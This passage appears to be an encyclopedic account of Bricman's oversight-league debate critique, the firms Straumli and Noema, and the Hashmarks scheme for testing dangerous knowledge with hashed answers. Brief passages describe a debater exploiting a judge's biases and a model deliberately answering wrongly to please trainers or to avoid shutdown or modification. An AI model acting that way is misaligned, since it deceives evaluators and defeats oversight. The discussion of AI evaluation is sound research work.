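Bricman replied that he had greatly underestimated the importance of clear, concise writing, and promised that future work would come with a short overview. He regarded the booklet as highly exploratory and more conceptual than applied, and agreed that the early results were poor. He said he would replace ArgRank with established methods from computational argumentation, and have software do the translation that a person had done in the ASPIC+ test. He also planned to train the model directly on the winning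 side's statements, so that old versions kept for a league would take little storage.

Steiner's deeper worry was that people and AI systems can easily win an argument without finding the truth. Bricman asked whether he meant deception, or arguments too tangled for a judge to follow. Steiner answered that the problem was broader. If a judge rewards things other than truth, a system that searches for high-scoring arguments can exploit the judge's biases without trying to deceive anyone. ArgRank, for example, rewards statements that support one another, so a debater could gain by repeating its claim in slightly different words.

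Bricman did not respond to this point in the discussion, and his planned changes don't resolve it. Established methods might judge better than ArgRank, but they would still apply fixed standards while the model kept improving, which he had designed the oversight league to avoid.

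## Straumli, Noema Research and benchmarks with hidden answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to test AI models for dangerous knowledge without revealing that knowledge. A hashmark is a benchmark, or standard test, whose publisher releases the correct answers only in cryptographically hashed form. The paper is dated 1 December 2023, five months after Bricman announced the booklet on truth, and lists Bricman's affiliation as Straumli AI.

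### The two companies

Public information about Straumli and Noema Research is scarce. Their founding dates, staff, investors and present status are all unclear.

The best description of Straumli comes from *Towards AI Safety Infrastructure Talk and Outline*, a forum post about a talk Bricman gave for Alignment Jam, which runs AI safety research events. Straumli wanted to design infrastructure that would help developers, auditors, regulators and users of AI coordinate with one another. The talk covered five examples. Hashmarking was the only one with a paper behind it, and the other four were proposals:

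- The **Responsible Pioneer Protocol** would tell AI companies whether any competitor was more than, say, 10% ahead on some measure, without revealing anyone's actual progress. It builds on a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Bricman hoped companies would be more cautious if they knew nobody was far ahead. If somebody was, of course, the news might make the others hurry.
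- **Neural certificate authorities** would let auditors sign their test results, so that others could detect tampering and build on the findings.
- **Latent differential privacy** would combine embeddings with methods for protecting individuals' data, so that people could contribute personal data to a model's training.
- A **cognitive kill switch** would protect models that anyone can download. Attempts to train away the safety guardrails would drive some of the model's internal signals to zero, which would make further training difficult.

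A commenter connected with the research group Apart wrote under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Towards AI Safety Infrastructure Talk and Outline* that they looked forward to Straumli's entry into AI evaluations. The commenter disclosed that Straumli had donated the prize money for a "Governance Sprint". The source of Straumli's money is unknown.

There is even less public information about Noema Research. Its GitHub page offers Pinboard, a tool that lets programmers "pin" the files an AI assistant should consider when helping with their code. A bookmark that klotz (2024) saved on 10 July describes Pinboard as a Noema product, so the company was active by then. The GitHub page lists no public members and doesn't mention Bricman, but it includes a landing page whose name begins with straumlixyz, which suggests a connection between the companies. It is unclear whether one became the other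 or they operated side by side.

### Why the answers need hiding

Developers of ordinary benchmarks publish the questions with the correct answers so that anyone can score a model. For a test on biological weapons or cyberattacks, the published answers would also serve as a reference for attackers. One alternative is to require AI developers to submit their models to closed testing, but Bricman worried that compulsory tests might slow development and erode trust.

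But without such tests, regulators may underestimate what a model knows, which could make it easier for criminals to misuse, or overestimate it, which could needlessly deprive the public of useful applications. Bricman therefore wanted a test that lets people check how much they or their models already know about a subject while teaching them as little as possible.

He borrowed the solution from password storage. A well-designed website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the kind of fingerprint he had once compared embeddings to. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and checks that it matches the stored hash. Nobody can feasibly run the calculation backwards, so a thief who steals the hashes still has to guess the passwords.

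### How a hashmark works

Suppose an auditor wants to test knowledge of birds, and one question is "What is the scientific name of the European robin?" The answer is *Erithacus rubecula*. The protocol has four steps.

1. **Experts write the test.** Each expert writes questions and answers in their own field. They hash each answer together with its question and send the auditor the readable questions and the hashed answers.
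2. **Experts answer one another's questions.** The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote, without any answers. The experts answer those they are confident about, leave the rest blank, hash their answers in the same way and return them.
3. **The auditor filters the questions.** The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, then any question on which their hashes disagree. If five ornithologists independently produce the same hash for the robin question, the auditor can be fairly sure the answer is right without ever seeing it.
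4. **The auditor publishes the result.** Anyone can download the questions and the hashed answers. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its answers with the same settings and counts the matches. If 62 of 100 hashes match, the model scores 62%.

The third step lets someone who knows nothing about birds check the quality of a test about them. But if one expert writes "E. rubecula" and the others write the full name, the hashes look unrelated, and the auditor can't tell a difference in style from a real disagreement. Scoring has the same problem, since a model that gives the right name with an extra word gets no credit. Bricman therefore asked for questions with narrow, unambiguous answers, such as the standard name of a chemical.

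Besides facts, someone planning an attack needs practical know-how that this requirement leaves out, such as how to notice that a procedure is going wrong and what to do about it. Experts could each explain that correctly in different words, and a hashmark would reject all their explanations.

### The cost of guessing

Although nobody can reverse the hash, anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. An attacker could try every possible sequence of characters, or go through a list of plausible answers, such as a catalogue of birds. Ordinary hash functions are fast enough for a computer to check a long list almost instantly.

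Bricman's main defence was slow hashing, which uses a function designed to take a lot of time and memory. He suggested argon2id, a standard choice for passwords, with 100 MiB of memory and 128 rehashings. He estimated that one ordinary processor core could then compute about one hash per minute. The version of *Hashmarks* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the same speed for 32 rehashings. At least one of these figures must be off, since 128 rehashings should take about four times as long as 32, but developers can adjust the settings to get the speed they want.

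He also used the question as a "salt", hashing it together with the answer. "Erithacus rubecula" therefore has a different hash under each question, so an attacker has to hash a catalogue of birds again for each one. Without a salt, the attacker could hash the catalogue once and look up the answer to every question in the test.

On LessWrong, Bricman told a reader that a million hashes would take one processor core "a couple years". A year has 525,600 minutes, so a million guesses at one hash per minute take about 1.9 years. The table applies the same rate to other questions and assumes that the attacker has to try every candidate.

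| Possible answers | Number of guesses | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| A month of the year | 12 | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
| A bird species | about 11,000 | 7.6 days | 11 minutes |
| A list of a million candidates | 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 17 hours |
| Any string of ten letters | 26¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 270 million years | 270,000 years |

An attacker can shorten the couple of years by splitting the list among many machines. A million guesses would take one core about 16,700 hours. At 5 cents an hour to rent a core, a hypothetical but plausible price, the whole search would cost about $830 for one question.

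Making the hash even slower can't protect a question with few plausible answers, because it slows honest users by the same factor. For a yes-or-no question to withstand guessing for a year, each hash would have to take about six months, and so would checking a single answer from a model. The protection depends on the attacker needing many more guesses than the developer, who needs only one, and with two possible answers the attacker never needs more than two. Multiple-choice questions, a common format for AI benchmarks, are nearly as weak.

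### When the attacker knows a little

The reader on LessWrong had pointed out that an attacker with some expertise could list the likeliest answers and could usually compute enough hashes, thousands or even millions, to find the true one unless it was extremely obscure. The reader suspected that suitable questions would be rare. Bricman replied that slow hashing was one defence, that the hashing could be made slower as needed, and that he would welcome other ideas. Slow hashing helps against a list of a million names, but someone who can narrow the robin question down to 20 birds needs only 20 minutes, or 40 if each hash takes twice as long.

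The paper already discussed a version of this attack, which Bricman called "likelihood prioritization". A language model that is usually wrong when asked once may still produce the right answer at least once in a hundred attempts. Its owner could hash all hundred answers and see which one matches.

Bricman replied that a hashmark only has to make the search hard enough that attackers look elsewhere, and that a model that gets the answer within a hundred tries already has some of the knowledge. He suggested treating knowledge as a matter of degree, measured by how efficiently a system narrows down the possibilities. That seems a reasonable account of knowledge, but it doesn't remove the danger. Before the test came out, the model's owner had a hundred candidates and no easy way to choose between them. With the published hash, the owner can identify the right one, and Bricman acknowledged that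 this confirmation could be valuable to bad actors.

The protection also weakens as models improve, because better models make shorter lists. This makes the protocol least secure against the most capable models, which auditors most need to measure.

Bricman considered a test that would reveal only how many answers were correct. An attacker could still find out whether a particular answer was right by changing it and running the test again. If the score drops from 20 out of 50 to 19, the original answer was right.

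### Other limits

Hashing does not make a model or its developer honest. A model might know the right answer but give a wrong one because its training rewarded pleasing answers over true ones. More speculatively, it might do so because it expected developers to shut it down or modify it if they learned what it could do. A developer could also announce a false score. Bricman described hashmarks as useful only to people who sincerely want to know what their own models can do. He hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, might one day let developers prove their scores.

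Bricman was less worried that criminals would use a hashmark to train a dangerous model. Training works best when a model gets credit for partial progress, but a hash only shows whether an answer matches exactly. The slow hash calculation would also make training more expensive.

The readable questions are a harder problem because they could draw attention to dangerous subjects, and the obvious secrecy might make people more curious. Bricman suggested mixing serious questions with many unimportant ones so that attackers would waste effort on the wrong targets. This makes the scores harder to interpret. If only 10 of 100 questions are serious, a model could score 90% while missing all 10, or score 10% by answering only those 10. Bricman thought both cases extremely unlikely. An auditor could rule them out by keeping a private list of the serious questions and asking developers for per-question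 results, but would still have to trust those results.

He also considered hiding the later questions and unlocking them with the correct answers to earlier ones. The first questions would still be readable, though, and would attract all the attention. A model that failed the first stage could never take the rest of the test, even if it would have done well on it.

### A third party between tester and developer

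Nathan Helm-Burger, who was writing sensitive tests himself, argued in the LessWrong discussion that the biggest issue was the questions, which would inevitably contain too much dangerous information even without answers. Some would be unsafe to publish, he said, even when mixed with any plausible number of harmless ones. He proposed an organisation that both sides trust, similar to an escrow company holding money during a sale. The tester would send it the private questions, and the developer a copy of the model. It would run the test on secure computers, report the score, and then delete everything in a way that both sides could verify.

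Bricman liked the idea and thought strict confidentiality agreements could at first replace proof of deletion. But he objected that large models run on systems built specially by their developers and would be difficult to move, so he would have preferred the model to stay where it was. Helm-Burger replied that an international inspector could set up the test inside the developer's own data centre and take responsibility for deleting the questions and logs.

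Google has since tried something similar, using technology instead of the inspector. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the company was testing one of its smaller Gemini models inside a sealed computing environment. The outside testers can't see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and Google can't see the questions. This protects the questions as well as the answers, which a hashmark can't do. But the sealed environment is part of Google's cloud service, so testers have to rely on Google's technology and the cryptographic evidence it provides.

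### Later use

In the outline of his talk, Bricman wrote that Straumli was already using hashmarking, but he didn't name a client, a test or a result. When he posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he had considered circulating a couple of trial hashmarks within weeks, but it is unclear whether he did.

Other researchers have continued to look for ways to run open tests without revealing the answers, mostly for a different reason. Benchmark answers posted online can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. *CapBencher* is a method for publishing benchmarks without fully disclosing the answers. *P4Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, uses zero-knowledge proofs, the technique Bricman had hoped for, to let anyone verify results on private mathematics tests.

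The main alternative for testing dangerous capabilities is to give outsiders more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine leading AI companies using confidential information, including model internals, records of decisions and interviews with staff. These auditors could check whether a company had reported its scores truthfully, while hashmarks rely on the company's honesty. However, the auditors would need the company's cooperation, whereas anyone can download and use a hashmark.
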